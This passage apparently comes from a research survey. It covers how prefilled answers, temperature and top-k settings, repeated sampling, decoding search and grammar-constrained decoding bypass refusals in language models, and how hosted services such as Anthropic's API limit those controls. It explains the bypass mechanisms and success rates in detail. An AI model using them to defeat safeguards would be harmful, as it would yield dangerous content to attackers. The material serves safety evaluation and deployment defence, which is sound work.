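All of these rates come from automated judges, and the choice of judge can change a result greatly. For plain ClearHarm requests to Qwen3-Next Instruct, Qwen3Guard found at least one harmful answer over 115 tries for 69.8% of the requests. The figure was 11.2% with gpt-oss-safeguard and 7.3% when both judges had to agree. Requiring agreement is cautious and probably causes the study to miss some harmful answers. A manual check found a few errors in both directions, but they did not appear to change the overall trends.

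The comparison between plain and prefilled requests is more reliable than any single rate, because the same judges applied the same threshold to both. For Kimi-K2-Thinking, the difference is too large to be explained by a moderate number of misjudged answers.

Nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. Doing so would require expertise in sensitive fields, and publishing the results could be dangerous. The researchers expect most answers to be correct because the same models are usually accurate on harmless questions. However, the loss of accuracy in gpt-oss-120b is a reason for caution, since an answer can be detailed and confident but wrong. A success in this study means that two other models rated the answer as strong help. It does not show that a person could use the answer to cause harm.

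Most of the requests were also general questions asking for information. Struppek and colleagues did not test highly specialised problems, such as how to carry out a particular chemical conversion under given conditions. They expect prefilling to work on these too, but acknowledge that the quality of the answers could differ. Prefilling overcomes a model's unwillingness to answer, which is probably the main barrier for general questions. It does not improve the model's knowledge or reasoning, which may be what limits it on specialised ones.

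A smaller uncertainty is that the researchers tested the biggest models, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2-Thinking, in a compressed form that stores each weight in 4 bits. Compression can alter a model's behaviour, though the tests with and without prefilling used the same compressed copy of each model. Many people who run such large models on their own hardware also compress them.

### Three simple prefills on small models

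An attacker can get a high success rate from some models with far fewer than 115 prefills. *Sockpuppetting* (Dotsinski and Eustratiadis, 2026) tested three simple variants of one standard opening, which differed only in formatting and layout, and counted a request as a success if any of the three worked. The success rate was 22% for Gemma-7B, 90% for Llama-3.1-8B and 99% for Qwen3-8B.

These figures come from the ICML 2026 workshop version of the paper. Press reports quote an earlier version, so their numbers may differ. The test used the first 100 AdvBench requests, with one answer per prefill, and the runtime always picked the most likely token. Gemma-3-27B was the only judge. The percentages are not directly comparable with those in the FAR.AI study, which used a different dataset, judge and number of tries.

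Prefilling Qwen3-8B's answer with the standard opening succeeded on 61% of requests, and a minor change in punctuation and spacing raised this to 98%. Without an attack, Qwen3-8B appeared to be the least willing of the three models to answer harmful requests, so ranking them by plain refusals would have rated the most vulnerable model as the safest.

Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggest that a prefill works less well when it differs from the model's usual style. None of the three models normally starts an answer the way the standard opening does, even to harmless questions. This fits FAR.AI's finding that general statements of agreement are weak prefills, and is another reason to test a model with several openings.

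Gemma-7B often started to comply and then broke off to refuse, sometimes so abruptly that the text stopped making sense. Dotsinski and Eustratiadis suggest this may explain its lower rate.

All the simple prefill tests on the three models took about 7 hours on one high-end graphics processor, compared with about 64 hours for an adversarial suffix search on individual requests. The prefills also succeeded far more often than the suffix attack, but this advantage is uncertain because the researchers' version of the attack performed poorly. Published success rates for that attack on one older Llama model range from 23.7% to 88%.

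They also used a search program to find text for the start of the answer itself. This hybrid method reached 31% on Gemma-7B, somewhat more than the three simple prefills combined. On the other two models, it needed much more computing but did worse than the best simple prefill. For most defenders, the simple prefills are the more urgent concern.

### Tests of models from 2026

Small models from 2026 show the same weakness. *J-Anchor* (Yang, Zhao and Li, 2026) measured how well models resisted prefills before adding its own defence. It used three sets of harmful requests, AdvBench, StrongREJECT and HarmBench, and a classifier that judged only the newly generated text. The ranges in the table cover all three sets, with one answer per request and no defence.

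| Model | No prefill | Short prefill | 500-token prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9–10.1% | 54.1–65.2% | 88.0–90.4% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0–5.0% | 80.5–89.0% | 90.6–94.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, reasoning off | 0–1.3% | 64.2–79.0% | 83.0–91.7% |

The two newer models refused plain requests slightly more often than Llama-3.1-8B but were more vulnerable to the short prefill. Gemma 4 E4B did not show the resistance that Dotsinski and Eustratiadis saw in the much older Gemma-7B, although the two tests used different prefills and judges. The 500-token attack is harder to carry out because the attacker must first obtain the prefill text, which at that length can contain a substantial part of a harmful answer.

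Qwen3.5-4B scores 98.57 for robustness to jailbreak prompts in *aiXamine* (2026), an evaluation of safety and security across many models. That is slightly above the 98.46 of Claude 4.5, a hosted model. Those attacks change only the request. Yang and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning stage in their prefill tests, which may explain some of the difference in results. Even so, a buyer who looked only at the jailbreak score would not learn that a short prefill succeeds on most requests.

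There is less evidence on larger models from 2026. *Prefilling the Reasoning Channel* (Brůna, Bridges and Ek, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model with 284 billion parameters that DeepSeek released in April 2026. The tests used DeepSeek's hosted API, which accepts prefills in both the answer and the reasoning stage. The model had one try at each of 100 AdvBench requests.

| What the researchers supplied | Attack success rate |
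|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| General opening | 19% |
| Opening that names the request | 56% |
| Harmful reasoning only | 0% |
| Harmful reasoning and general opening | 65% |
| Harmful reasoning and opening that names the request | 76% |

The difference between the two openings again shows how much a simple test can understate the vulnerability. With the general opening, DeepSeek V4 Flash produced some harmful text and then stopped in a further 22% of cases, which the researchers did not count as successful attacks. The model therefore seems to recover from a bad start more often than many of the models in the FAR.AI study, though trying each request only once also keeps the success rates down.

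The 0% result for harmful reasoning alone and the FAR.AI study, in which prefilled reasoning often worked, involved different kinds of prefill. Brůna and colleagues supplied a complete line of reasoning that ended with a finished sentence, and they think this left the model free to begin its answer with a refusal. The FAR.AI prefills only started the reasoning, and the model then wrote the harmful text itself as it continued reasoning.

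DeepSeek V4 Flash also acted as the judge, so it scored its own answers. One of the researchers checked 100 of these scores by hand and agreed with 92. The tests used a hosted API, and DeepSeek does not document whether it applies safety filters by default. If it does, a deployer who ran the same weights without filters could see higher success rates.

The same test found a success rate of at most 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5, even though Anthropic's API accepted prefills for that model at the time. A model that can continue text written by someone else is therefore not necessarily highly vulnerable. However, the result does not show how much of the resistance comes from the model's weights and how much from the service around them. Only the resistance in the weights would remain if someone could download the model.

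## What do temperature and other sampling settings do to refusals?

Raising the temperature makes a safety-trained model somewhat less likely to refuse, but recent models still refuse most of the same requests even at very high temperatures. Sending the same request many times often produces more harmful answers than a moderate change of temperature does. Someone who runs a model locally can do both without limit. They can also ban particular words or force the answer into a format that can't express a refusal.

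### From scores to tokens

At each step, the model gives every token v in its vocabulary a score zᵥ, known as a logit. The runtime converts these scores into probabilities, using the temperature T:

P(v) = exp(zᵥ / T) / Σᵤ exp(zᵤ / T),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A temperature of 1 gives the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures favour the likeliest tokens more strongly, and higher ones bring the probabilities closer together. At a temperature of 0, runtimes simply pick the token with the highest score, which is known as greedy decoding.

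Top-k and top-p both keep a set S of likely tokens, discard the rest and rescale:

P′(v) = P(v) / P(S) if v is in S, and 0 otherwise,

where P(S) is the total probability of the tokens in S. With top-k, S contains the k most likely tokens. With top-p, it is the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. So top-k always keeps the same number of tokens, while top-p keeps very few when the model is confident.

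Suppose a model has only two possible first tokens, one that begins a refusal and one that begins to comply, and the refusal's logit is higher by 4. Then

P(comply) = 1 / (1 + exp(4 / T)).

If each sampled response independently has probability p of complying with a request, the chance that at least one of n responses complies is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Temperature | Compliance in one draw | At least one in 10 draws | At least one in 100 draws |
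|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 16.6% | 84% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 72% | over 99.9% |

Raising the temperature changes the model's output distribution, making each response more likely to comply. Repeated sampling gives an unlikely response more chances to appear, even though the distribution stays the same. At a temperature of 1, this model refuses 98% of the time, so someone who asks 100 times will probably see it comply at least once.

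Top-p can block both effects. With a top-p of 0.95 and a temperature of 1, the refusal token's 98.2% probability exceeds the top-p threshold by itself, so the runtime discards the compliant token and repeated sampling can't produce it. If the runtime applies temperature before top-p, a temperature of 2 lowers the refusal token's probability to 88.1%, and the compliant token becomes available again. A top-k of 2 keeps both tokens at any temperature above 0.

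### What higher temperatures do to a single answer

*Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-Source LLMs via Exploiting Generation* (Huang, Gupta and colleagues, October 2023) showed that changing sampling settings such as temperature was enough to substantially raise the rate of harmful answers from safety-trained models, according to *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026).

Howard and colleagues measured how temperature affects refusals in seven models, including Qwen3.8-27B and three sizes of Gemma 4. They collected the prompts that each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten answers to each at temperatures of 1, 1.5 and 2. They used votes from three guard models to decide whether each answer was a refusal.

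At a temperature of 2, an average of 91.9% of the answers were still coherent refusals, ranging from 84.0% for Qwen3.8-27B on one of the three test sets to 97.9% for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on another. Most of the decline can come above a temperature of 1.5. On JailbreakBench, a set of harmful and harmless requests, Llama-3.1-8B kept 99.7% of its refusals at a temperature of 1, 98.6% at 1.5 and 92.0% at 2.

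Not every lost refusal in these figures led to a harmful answer. The models had refused some harmless prompts, and losing those refusals does no damage. The researchers also counted garbled text as a lost refusal.

They avoided that second problem by checking whether at least one of the ten draws gave a coherent answer that was not a refusal. This happened for between 14.5% and 38.2% of the prompts, depending on the model and test set. If every prompt had the same 8.1% chance of losing its refusal on each draw, 57% would lose it at least once in ten draws. The measured figures are lower partly because garbled answers don't count and partly because some prompts lose their refusals often while others almost never do. The average rate per answer therefore can't be used directly to calculate the rate over repeated draws.

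High temperatures also degrade the text. With the top-p setting that Meta ships with Llama-3.1-8B, Howard and colleagues' detector flagged 70.5% of the answers as degenerate at a temperature of 1.5 and nearly all of them at 2. To keep this model coherent, the researchers had to use a different method of discarding unlikely tokens. An attacker who only raises the temperature may therefore avoid a refusal but still not get a useful answer.

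Other studies disagree about how much temperature matters at more usual settings. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. At a temperature of 0, the label changed between seeds for 4.9% to 12.0% of prompts, depending on the model, probably because of small numerical differences in the hardware's calculations and inconsistent judging. At a temperature of 1, it changed for 12.6% to 23.6%. Yet full compliance was lowest at a temperature of 1, at 3.0%, which Larsen suggests may be because the answers were less coherent.

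Reasoning models may be more sensitive to temperature. *SafeChain* (2025) reports that a safety score for a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 fell from 30% to below 20% as the temperature rose to 1.2. In *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), the success rate of a set of difficult jailbreak prompts rose sharply when the temperature exceeded 0.8. Top-p and top-k had little effect in the first study and a smaller effect than temperature in the second.

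Two studies found little or inconsistent effect. *Code Red!* (2025) used an optimisation program to search for the most harmful combination of temperature, top-p, top-k and a repetition penalty. After ten rounds on each of ten models, harmfulness had changed little. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared temperatures of 0 and 0.7 on models fine-tuned for the study. Those built on Llama always became more harmful at the higher temperature, but those built on Mistral showed no clear difference. Some of these null results may have occurred because the models already seldom refused, so changing the settings could remove few refusals. A deployer cannot assume that a temperature that is safe for one model is safe for another.

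### Asking the same question thousands of times

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested repeated draws on a much larger scale. They sent 313 plain StrongREJECT requests to five small models and drew 10,000 answers to each at a temperature of 1. The table compares these answers with one greedy answer per request. An answer counted as harmful if a judge model scored it at least 0.75 out of 1.

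| Model | Harmful greedy answer | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe in the first column. With a few samples, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen, but after 1,000 samples it had done so for more. A ranking based on a few samples may therefore not hold for someone who draws many more.

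Counting any success among 10,000 answers also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly marked one harmless answer in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests would have at least one false success. Only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B produced any success, which suggests that mistakes were rarer than this. Some of Llama's 74% could still be false, especially if the judge makes more mistakes with Llama's style of answer.

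Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show how much the measured success rate can depend on the judging method. They ran Llama-2-7B-Chat in Ollama at its default temperature of 0.8 and sampled 100 answers to each of 50 plain AdvBench requests. With one answer per request, none of their three judging methods found a success. With 100, the success rate was 100% according to a check for refusal phrases, 80% according to a trained classifier and 50% according to a larger language model with detailed instructions.

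Some of the apparent successes were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. One of the researchers read the answers and, without applying formal criteria, put the success rate at about 42%. Even this lower rate was reached with default settings and unaltered requests. But the model dates from 2023, and the FAR.AI tests of repeated plain requests found large differences between newer models.

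For an attacker, repeated sampling is slower than a prefill that works. In the two-token example, writing the compliant token into the answer takes one try at any temperature. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that most ordinary samples from a well-trained model repeat the refusal. Someone with a local machine can leave a program sampling overnight, but still has to find the rare useful answer among thousands of refusals.

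### Searching for answers that sampling would rarely find

A more deliberate approach is to search the possible answers instead of drawing them at random. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) define the "jailbreak oracle problem" as determining whether a model, given a particular prompt and decoding rule, could produce, with at least a certain probability, an answer that a given judge considers harmful.

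A fixed minimum probability would not work, because any particular long answer is extremely unlikely. For an answer of n tokens, they set the threshold at

τ(n) = ε × L(n),

where L(n) is the average probability of the first n tokens of an ordinary answer and ε is a small number, usually 0.0001. They interpret this as covering harmful answers that may appear once in 10,000 generations. That reading is too simple, since the threshold compares the probability of one exact answer with that of another exact answer. The total chance of harm also depends on how many different harmful answers there are.

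Their program, BOA, first draws ten answers in the usual way. If none is harmful, it searches a tree of possible answers in which each branch adds a token. A judge model scores partial answers, and BOA explores the most promising branches first. Near the start of the answer, where refusals are most probable, it gives unlikely tokens the same chance as likely ones. Later it follows the model's own probabilities, which keeps the text coherent.

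Lin and colleagues gave BOA ten minutes for each of 128 harmful prompts. On Llama-3.1-8B with its default settings, a top-p of 0.9 and a temperature of 0.6, BOA found harmful answers for 24.2% of the prompts. Ordinary sampling that processed the same number of tokens found them for 11.7%. With top-k sampling, BOA found harmful answers for more than 90% of the prompts whether k was 5, 10 or 20.

The difference follows from how top-p and top-k are defined. When Llama gives nearly all the probability to a refusal, top-p discards almost every other token. BOA found an average of about 2.3 candidate tokens per step under the default settings. A top-k of 5 always keeps five tokens, even if the last few are very unlikely, and one of them may begin a compliant answer. Shallow safety alignment then makes the rest of that answer much easier to reach.

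The result concerns what a search can find, which differs from what an ordinary user will see. A compliant token with a tiny probability remains unlikely under top-k, so normal sampling will seldom pick it. This probably explains why *SafeChain* found little effect from top-k with normal sampling. The gap between the two rules may also be smaller than it looks, because BOA ran out of time on 69.5% of the prompts in the default test and might have succeeded on some of them with more time.

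The results also depend on which judge classifies the answers. In development tests on Llama 2, the share of prompts judged to have a harmful answer ranged from 35% with a simple word filter to 70% with the model that the researchers eventually chose. They chose that model because it classified the most answers as harmful, which does not show that it was the most accurate.

BOA rarely succeeded against a model with latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave safely while its internal activity is under attack. BOA's success rate was zero with default settings and 2.3% with a top-k of 5. So the high rate on Llama-3.1-8B depends on both the model's training and the decoding rule.

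Thirty of the 128 prompts appeared safe on Llama-3.1-8B under the default settings but produced a harmful answer under other settings. Lin and colleagues say this supports Huang and colleagues' suggestion that safety training may fit a model too closely to its default settings. Another possible explanation is that the default settings discard more tokens, whatever settings the developers used in training. Comparing copies of one model trained under different sampling settings would help separate the two explanations.

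### Settings that can make a refusal impossible

Temperature leaves every token possible, and a runtime offers stronger controls. It can add a number bᵥ, called a bias, to a token's logit, or use a mask mᵥ that is 1 for permitted tokens and 0 for banned ones. The probability then becomes

P(v) = mᵥ exp((zᵥ + bᵥ) / T) / Σᵤ mᵤ exp((zᵤ + bᵤ) / T).

In the two-token example, a bias of 4 on the compliant token makes both openings equally likely. Banning the refusal token gives compliance a probability of 1, as a prefill would. Real models can refuse in many ways, so a model with a few words banned may still refuse in different words. A large enough bias can also make the text repetitive or meaningless.

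Runtimes enforce formats such as JSON through constrained decoding, which applies a mask of this kind at every step. The rules for the mask are often written as a grammar, as *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains.

If the grammar has no place for a refusal, the model cannot write one. This can be more restrictive than a prefill, because a grammar can apply until the last token, while a prefill controls only the opening and the model can still refuse later. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* (2026) reports that even ordinary programming-language grammars can lead models to write malicious code, with no change to the prompt or the weights. A deployer could therefore weaken refusals by accident while trying to get structured output. The risk extends to hosted models, since *When Grammar Guides the Attack* (2025)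 notes that OpenAI and Google also offer structured output through their hosted services.

The same control can enforce a refusal. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes constraining the first tokens so that the model always declines requests a classifier has marked as harmful.

These controls, like a prefill, do not add knowledge to a model. If a model lacks the knowledge to do something, forcing it to comply will probably produce a wrong answer that sounds confident.

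### What this means for safety tests

Many safety tests draw one answer per request at one setting. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), for example, used only the settings that each model's developer recommends, such as a temperature of 0.6 for one model and 1.1 for another. This is reasonable for estimating what ordinary users will see, but it cannot measure what happens when a deployer changes the settings, and it provides little evidence about rare answers.

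A single refusal is weak evidence that a model will always refuse the same request. If a tester samples 100 independent answers and all are refusals, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 3%, at a 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 100 answers would very likely include at least one harmful one.

How many answers to draw depends on the question. Larsen recommends one at a temperature of 0, three at low temperatures and more at higher ones. He measures how well a small sample predicts the model's most common response, which suits a deployer who wants to know what the model usually does, but someone seeking harmful output needs only one success. Luo and Gowda (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection*, conclude that about three answers reveal most of the observable harm, but they never drew more than five and judged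 them with simple automatic rules. Angell and colleagues kept finding new vulnerable requests in much longer runs.

Varying the settings matters, as does repeating the request. The FAR.AI study found that the strongest prefill fails on some requests where others succeed, and *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found the same pattern in two kinds of jailbreak prompt. Lin and colleagues' results suggest that this also applies to decoding rules.

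Testers with access to the weights can estimate rare risks without drawing tens of thousands of answers. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from an altered copy of the model that produces harm more often and then corrects for the alteration. If Q(xᵢ) is the probability of answer xᵢ under the altered copy, P(xᵢ) its probability under the original and h(xᵢ) is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise, the estimate from n answers is

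(1/n) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ).

An answer that the altered copy produces 100 times as often as the original counts as one hundredth of an answer. With this weighting, 500 answers are enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000. The method still depends on the judge, and it can miss kinds of harm that the altered copy rarely produces.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend reporting how the success rate grows with the number of tries, and giving plain requests the same number of tries and settings as any attack. Two models that both refuse on the first try could have very different success rates over repeated tries, and a deployer could use the results to estimate the risk for the number of tries their users can make.

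## How do hosted services limit the same controls?

The provider of a hosted model can remove a control at any time by rejecting requests that use it. According to Anthropic's documentation, its new models stopped accepting prefills, changes to the sampling settings and forced tool calls between February and September 2026. Anthropic also runs classifiers and keeps records, and its customers cannot opt out of either. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others can impose the same limits, but only on its own servers.

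### How Anthropic withdrew prefilling

Anthropic used to recommend prefilling. Its guide *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* suggested using it to skip introductory text, enforce formats such as JSON and keep Claude in character during role play. In 2024, researchers exploited the feature to get harmful answers from Claude models. Anthropic extended prefilling to requests that use tools in January 2025, according to its *Claude Platform release notes*. Even while it supported prefilling, Anthropic did not allow it together with extended thinking, its name for a reasoning stage.

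Claude Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, does not accept prefills. The API returns an error if a request ends with an assistant message instead of a user message. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* applies the same rule to all models from Claude 4.6 onwards, and its list of current models runs up to Claude Fable 5.2. Some older models, including Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, still accept prefills.

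Anthropic's stated reason is that its models have become more intelligent and better at following instructions, so customers no longer need prefilling for most of the tasks they used it for. The company acknowledges that customers also used prefills to get around unnecessary refusals, and says newer models refuse more appropriately. It does not mention attacks in its explanation. Customers of these models can no longer use the simplest prefill attack through Anthropic's API, but they can still put invented assistant messages earlier in the conversation.

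The older models will not stay available forever. Anthropic retired Opus 4.1 on 5 August 2026, and requests to it now fail. Anthropic has also removed Sonnet 4 from its API, though the model remains available through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. Still, the developer of an open-weight model cannot retire copies that people have already downloaded.

### Sampling settings and forced tool calls

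The table shows when each limit first appeared in a widely available Claude model, by the model's release date.

| Date | Model | New limit for customers |
|---|---|---|
| 5 August 2025 | Opus 4.1 | Can set temperature or top-p, but not both |
| 5 February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Cannot prefill the answer |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 | Cannot change temperature, top-p or top-k from the defaults |
| 9 June 2026 | Fable 5 | Cannot switch off the reasoning stage |
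| 1 September 2026 | Fable 5.1 | Cannot force a tool call |

The release notes for Opus 4.7 mention only "API breaking changes". The 28 May entry for Opus 4.8 describes the sampling rule and confirms that it already applied to Opus 4.7. Sonnet 5 followed on 30 June. In August, Anthropic removed the three sampling settings from its Python library.

A forced tool call makes the model respond by calling a function that the customer has described, such as one that looks up the weather. On Fable 5.1, the customer can either forbid tools or let the model decide whether to call one. When the model decides, it can also answer in words, including by refusing.

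According to Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 5.5 migration guide*, Sonnet 5.5 rejects prefills, sampling settings, forced tool calls and fixed reasoning budgets. It also rejects the old setting for switching reasoning off, but has a new one that stops the model from reasoning before it answers. Opus 5.5 has no such option, according to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*. This difference could matter for safety, because skipping the reasoning stage made some open-weight models much easier to attack and others harder.

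Neither the release notes nor the migration guide gives a reason for the limits on sampling and tool calls. The sampling limit probably does little by itself to prevent harmful answers. In open-weight models, a moderate change in temperature often matters less than repeating the request, and customers can still repeat requests at the default settings.

A provider can also change the defaults. In May 2025, Anthropic lowered the default top-p for all its models from 0.999 to 0.99 to improve answers and reduce tool errors. Lowering top-p can also exclude rare answers. If a model gives a refusal token a probability of 99.5%, a top-p of 0.99 discards every alternative, while 0.999 keeps at least one. Customers could restore the old value at the time, but they cannot do so on the newer models.

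### What developers lost, and the substitutes

Anthropic suggests a different substitute for each use of a prefill. For a fixed format, it recommends structured outputs, which constrain the answer to a schema. This feature left beta testing on 29 January 2026, a week before Anthropic removed prefills in Opus 4.6. To avoid introductory text, customers can use the system prompt to ask for a direct answer. To resume an interrupted answer, they can quote its last words in a user message and ask the model to continue.

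Most of these substitutes replace a fixed opening with a request, which the model can ignore or refuse. This makes them safer than a prefill but less dependable for a program that needs exact text. Structured outputs come closest to the control a prefill gave, though a schema can also leave the model no way to refuse.

Developers complained about the change, including some who used Claude through other companies' products. *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*, by cormierjohn, describes requests to Opus 4.7 failing on Databricks, a data platform that resells access to Claude. Prefills could no longer be used to force a format, resume after an interruption or continue some tasks that involve tools. cormierjohn ran a small program that deleted the final assistant message before forwarding each request. This stopped the failures, but applications that relied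 on the prefill then got worse results without any error.

A Databricks employee replied that the company's own server rejected the prefill and suggested sending such requests directly to Anthropic. That would not help with Opus 4.7, which also rejects prefills, according to Anthropic's documentation.

The sampling limit caused similar trouble. In *Opus 4.7 not functioning on Bedrock because of Temperature deprecation / 400*, a user of the code editor Cursor reported that the model did not work through Amazon's hosting service, Bedrock. Cursor's staff confirmed that their software was still sending a temperature setting. In *Claude Opus 4.6 has become unusable*, a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity complained that more than 70% of requests failed, and posted Anthropic's prefill error. The error dates from June 2026, four months after Opus 4.6 stopped supporting prefills, so a change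 in Antigravity's requests seems a likelier cause than a new rule at Anthropic. These individual reports do not show how many developers had the same problems.

### The same model can have different rules elsewhere

A customer who reaches a model through an intermediary also depends on what the intermediary does with each request. OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, accepts requests that include sampling settings for Opus 4.7 but ignores the settings. A researcher who used it to compare refusals at several temperatures would unknowingly repeat the same test and might conclude that temperature does not affect refusals.

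Intermediaries can also be more permissive than the model's provider. On Fable 5.1, Anthropic's API checks whether the customer has edited the conversation that came before a stored piece of the model's reasoning. For accounts created since 31 August 2026, the API returns an error if it detects an edit. OpenRouter says this enforcement does not apply to requests sent through its service.

Other providers set different limits. DeepSeek's API accepted prefills in both the answer and the reasoning stage when Brůna and colleagues tested DeepSeek V4 Flash in 2026. The guide to vLLM 0.9.0 lists top-k and the option to continue an unfinished final message among vLLM's additions to OpenAI's interface, which suggests that OpenAI supported neither at the time. Google and OpenAI offer structured output, so their customers can control the form of an answer without a prefill.

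### Classifiers around the model

A prefill can stop the model from refusing, but a hosted service can still block the answer. Fable 5 runs safety classifiers on the request and again while the model generates its response. The second check can detect harmful content however the answer began. When a classifier declines a request, the API reports a refusal, and customers have no setting to turn the classifiers off.

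Opus 5.5 has classifiers for cybersecurity and biology. Sonnet 5.5 can also decline requests that might help develop competing AI models, try to make it reveal its internal reasoning, or fall into a general category of other harms. Anthropic warns that harmless work can trigger the general category. Customers can choose to have requests declined under the cybersecurity and competing-model categories retried automatically on the older Sonnet 5, but not those declined under biology.

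Fable 5 never returns its raw reasoning, and customers can see at most a summary. They therefore could not collect harmful text from the reasoning the way FAR.AI's researchers did with open-weight models.

Classifiers still make mistakes, and repeated attempts can exploit them. Suppose, hypothetically, that an attack makes a model produce harmful text in half of all tries and the classifiers catch 95% of those answers. Then 2.5% of tries succeed, and 115 independent tries have about a 95% chance of at least one success. Real tries are not independent, because a classifier that recognises the subject of a request will probably catch it every time. But some repeated attacks can still succeed, so a provider also needs to detect users who keep trying.

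Developers have criticised Anthropic for blocking too much. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. Anthropic said in June that it was starting cautiously and would improve. With Fable 5.1, it promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session for some users. Fewer interventions could mean fewer mistaken interventions or a looser standard, and the percentages alone do not show which.

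### Accounts, records and bans

Customers of a hosted service need an account, so the provider can link each customer's requests. It can then limit how fast a customer sends requests, investigate a pattern of refusals and close the account. On Opus 5.5, refused requests count towards the customer's rate limit.

Price alone does little to stop someone from sampling a hosted model many times. Angell and colleagues drew 10,000 answers per request in their search for rare failures. At Opus 5.5's rate of $20 per million output tokens, that many 500-token answers would cost $100, plus charges for input and reasoning. However, someone who tried this through a hosted API would leave a long record.

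Some customers have agreements that the provider will not store their data, but Anthropic makes an exception for its most capable models. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, both models require 30 days of data retention unless the company expressly authorises otherwise, and the API rejects requests from organisations that have not enabled retention. Anthropic can also preserve content from customers who manage their own encryption keys. According to the release notes, it may do this to investigate policy violations, among other reasons, and either a human reviewer or an automated safety system can start the process.

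A provider that knows its customers can also relax its rules for some of them. Anthropic invites people who do legitimate security work to apply to its Cyber Verification Program. It offers Mythos 5.1, which has the same capabilities as Fable 5.1, only to approved customers. A local runtime has no comparable way to distinguish security researchers from criminals.

These limits don't stop every attack. An attacker can open new accounts, spread requests between providers or find wording that the classifiers miss, but each of these takes some effort and risks discovery.

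### When another company hosts an open-weight model

Many people use open-weight models through a hosting company, which loads the weights on its own servers and sells access. This makes the company the deployer, so it chooses the runtime, the settings customers can send and any filters. If it runs vLLM and passes requests through unchanged, customers can prefill answers and replace the chat template. The company can block both by checking requests first.

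The company that trained the model has little control over these choices, and two hosts of the same weights can choose differently. Customers may also be unable to tell which filters a host applies, as with DeepSeek's API, so a test result from one host may not apply to another.

A ban also achieves less when the hosted model has open weights. If Anthropic closes an account, the customer loses access to Claude unless they can get it through another account or company. Someone banned by the host of an open-weight model can move to another host, or download the same model and run it without supervision. The host's filters are still useful, because many people lack the hardware for the largest models or would rather not manage a server. The filters offer the least protection against a determined person with enough computing power.

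The table compares the three arrangements. "Host" means the company that runs an open-weight model for paying customers.

| | Hosted closed model | Hosted open-weight model | Self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the system prompt? | Customer, within the provider's rules | Customer, within the host's rules | Deployer |
| Who can write the start of the answer? | Provider, and customers if it allows them | Host, and customers if it allows them | Deployer |
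| Who sets the sampling settings? | Provider, and customers within its limits | Host, and customers within its limits | Deployer |
| Who can remove the safety training? | Provider | Host, or anyone who downloads the weights | Deployer |
| Who can remove the classifiers? | Provider | Host | Deployer |
| Who decides whether to keep records? | Provider | Host | Deployer |
| Who can cut off a user? | Provider | Host, on its own service only | Deployer, on its own server only |

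## What goes wrong when an application passes these controls to its users?

An application that forwards whatever messages and settings its users send gives them most of the deployer's control over what the model writes. The deployer can then no longer rely on the system prompt or the model's refusals, even if both worked well in testing. The damage depends mainly on what the application lets the model do. A user who gets past a refusal gets text the model would otherwise have withheld, and may also get other people's records if the model can query a customer database.

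An application can easily give its users these controls by mistake. A model keeps no memory between requests, so each request has to contain the whole conversation. The simplest way to build a chat page is to have the user's browser store the messages and send them all with every new question. The application passes them to the runtime and returns the answer. Even if the page shows only a text box, anyone who can edit a web request can change any of the messages and add their own settings.

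An OpenAI engineer told a developer who had asked for prefilling that the company had no plans to allow it, because it could get around some of OpenAI's safety training. Kien Do (2026) of TrendAI Research, part of the security company Trend Micro, reports the exchange in *Sockpuppeting: How a Single Line Can Bypass LLM Safety Guardrails*. A deployer who connects a runtime to a public page also has to decide whether to allow prefilling. Until they do, the runtime's defaults apply.

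### The assumption behind each control

A deployer who writes a system prompt assumes that the model will receive no competing instructions. That assumption is wrong if the application accepts system-role messages from users. In Ollama, for example, a user can then replace the deployer's rules by adding one field to the request. Putting the deployer's prompt first in the message list may not help, because some chat templates accept another system message later in the list, and the model may follow either.

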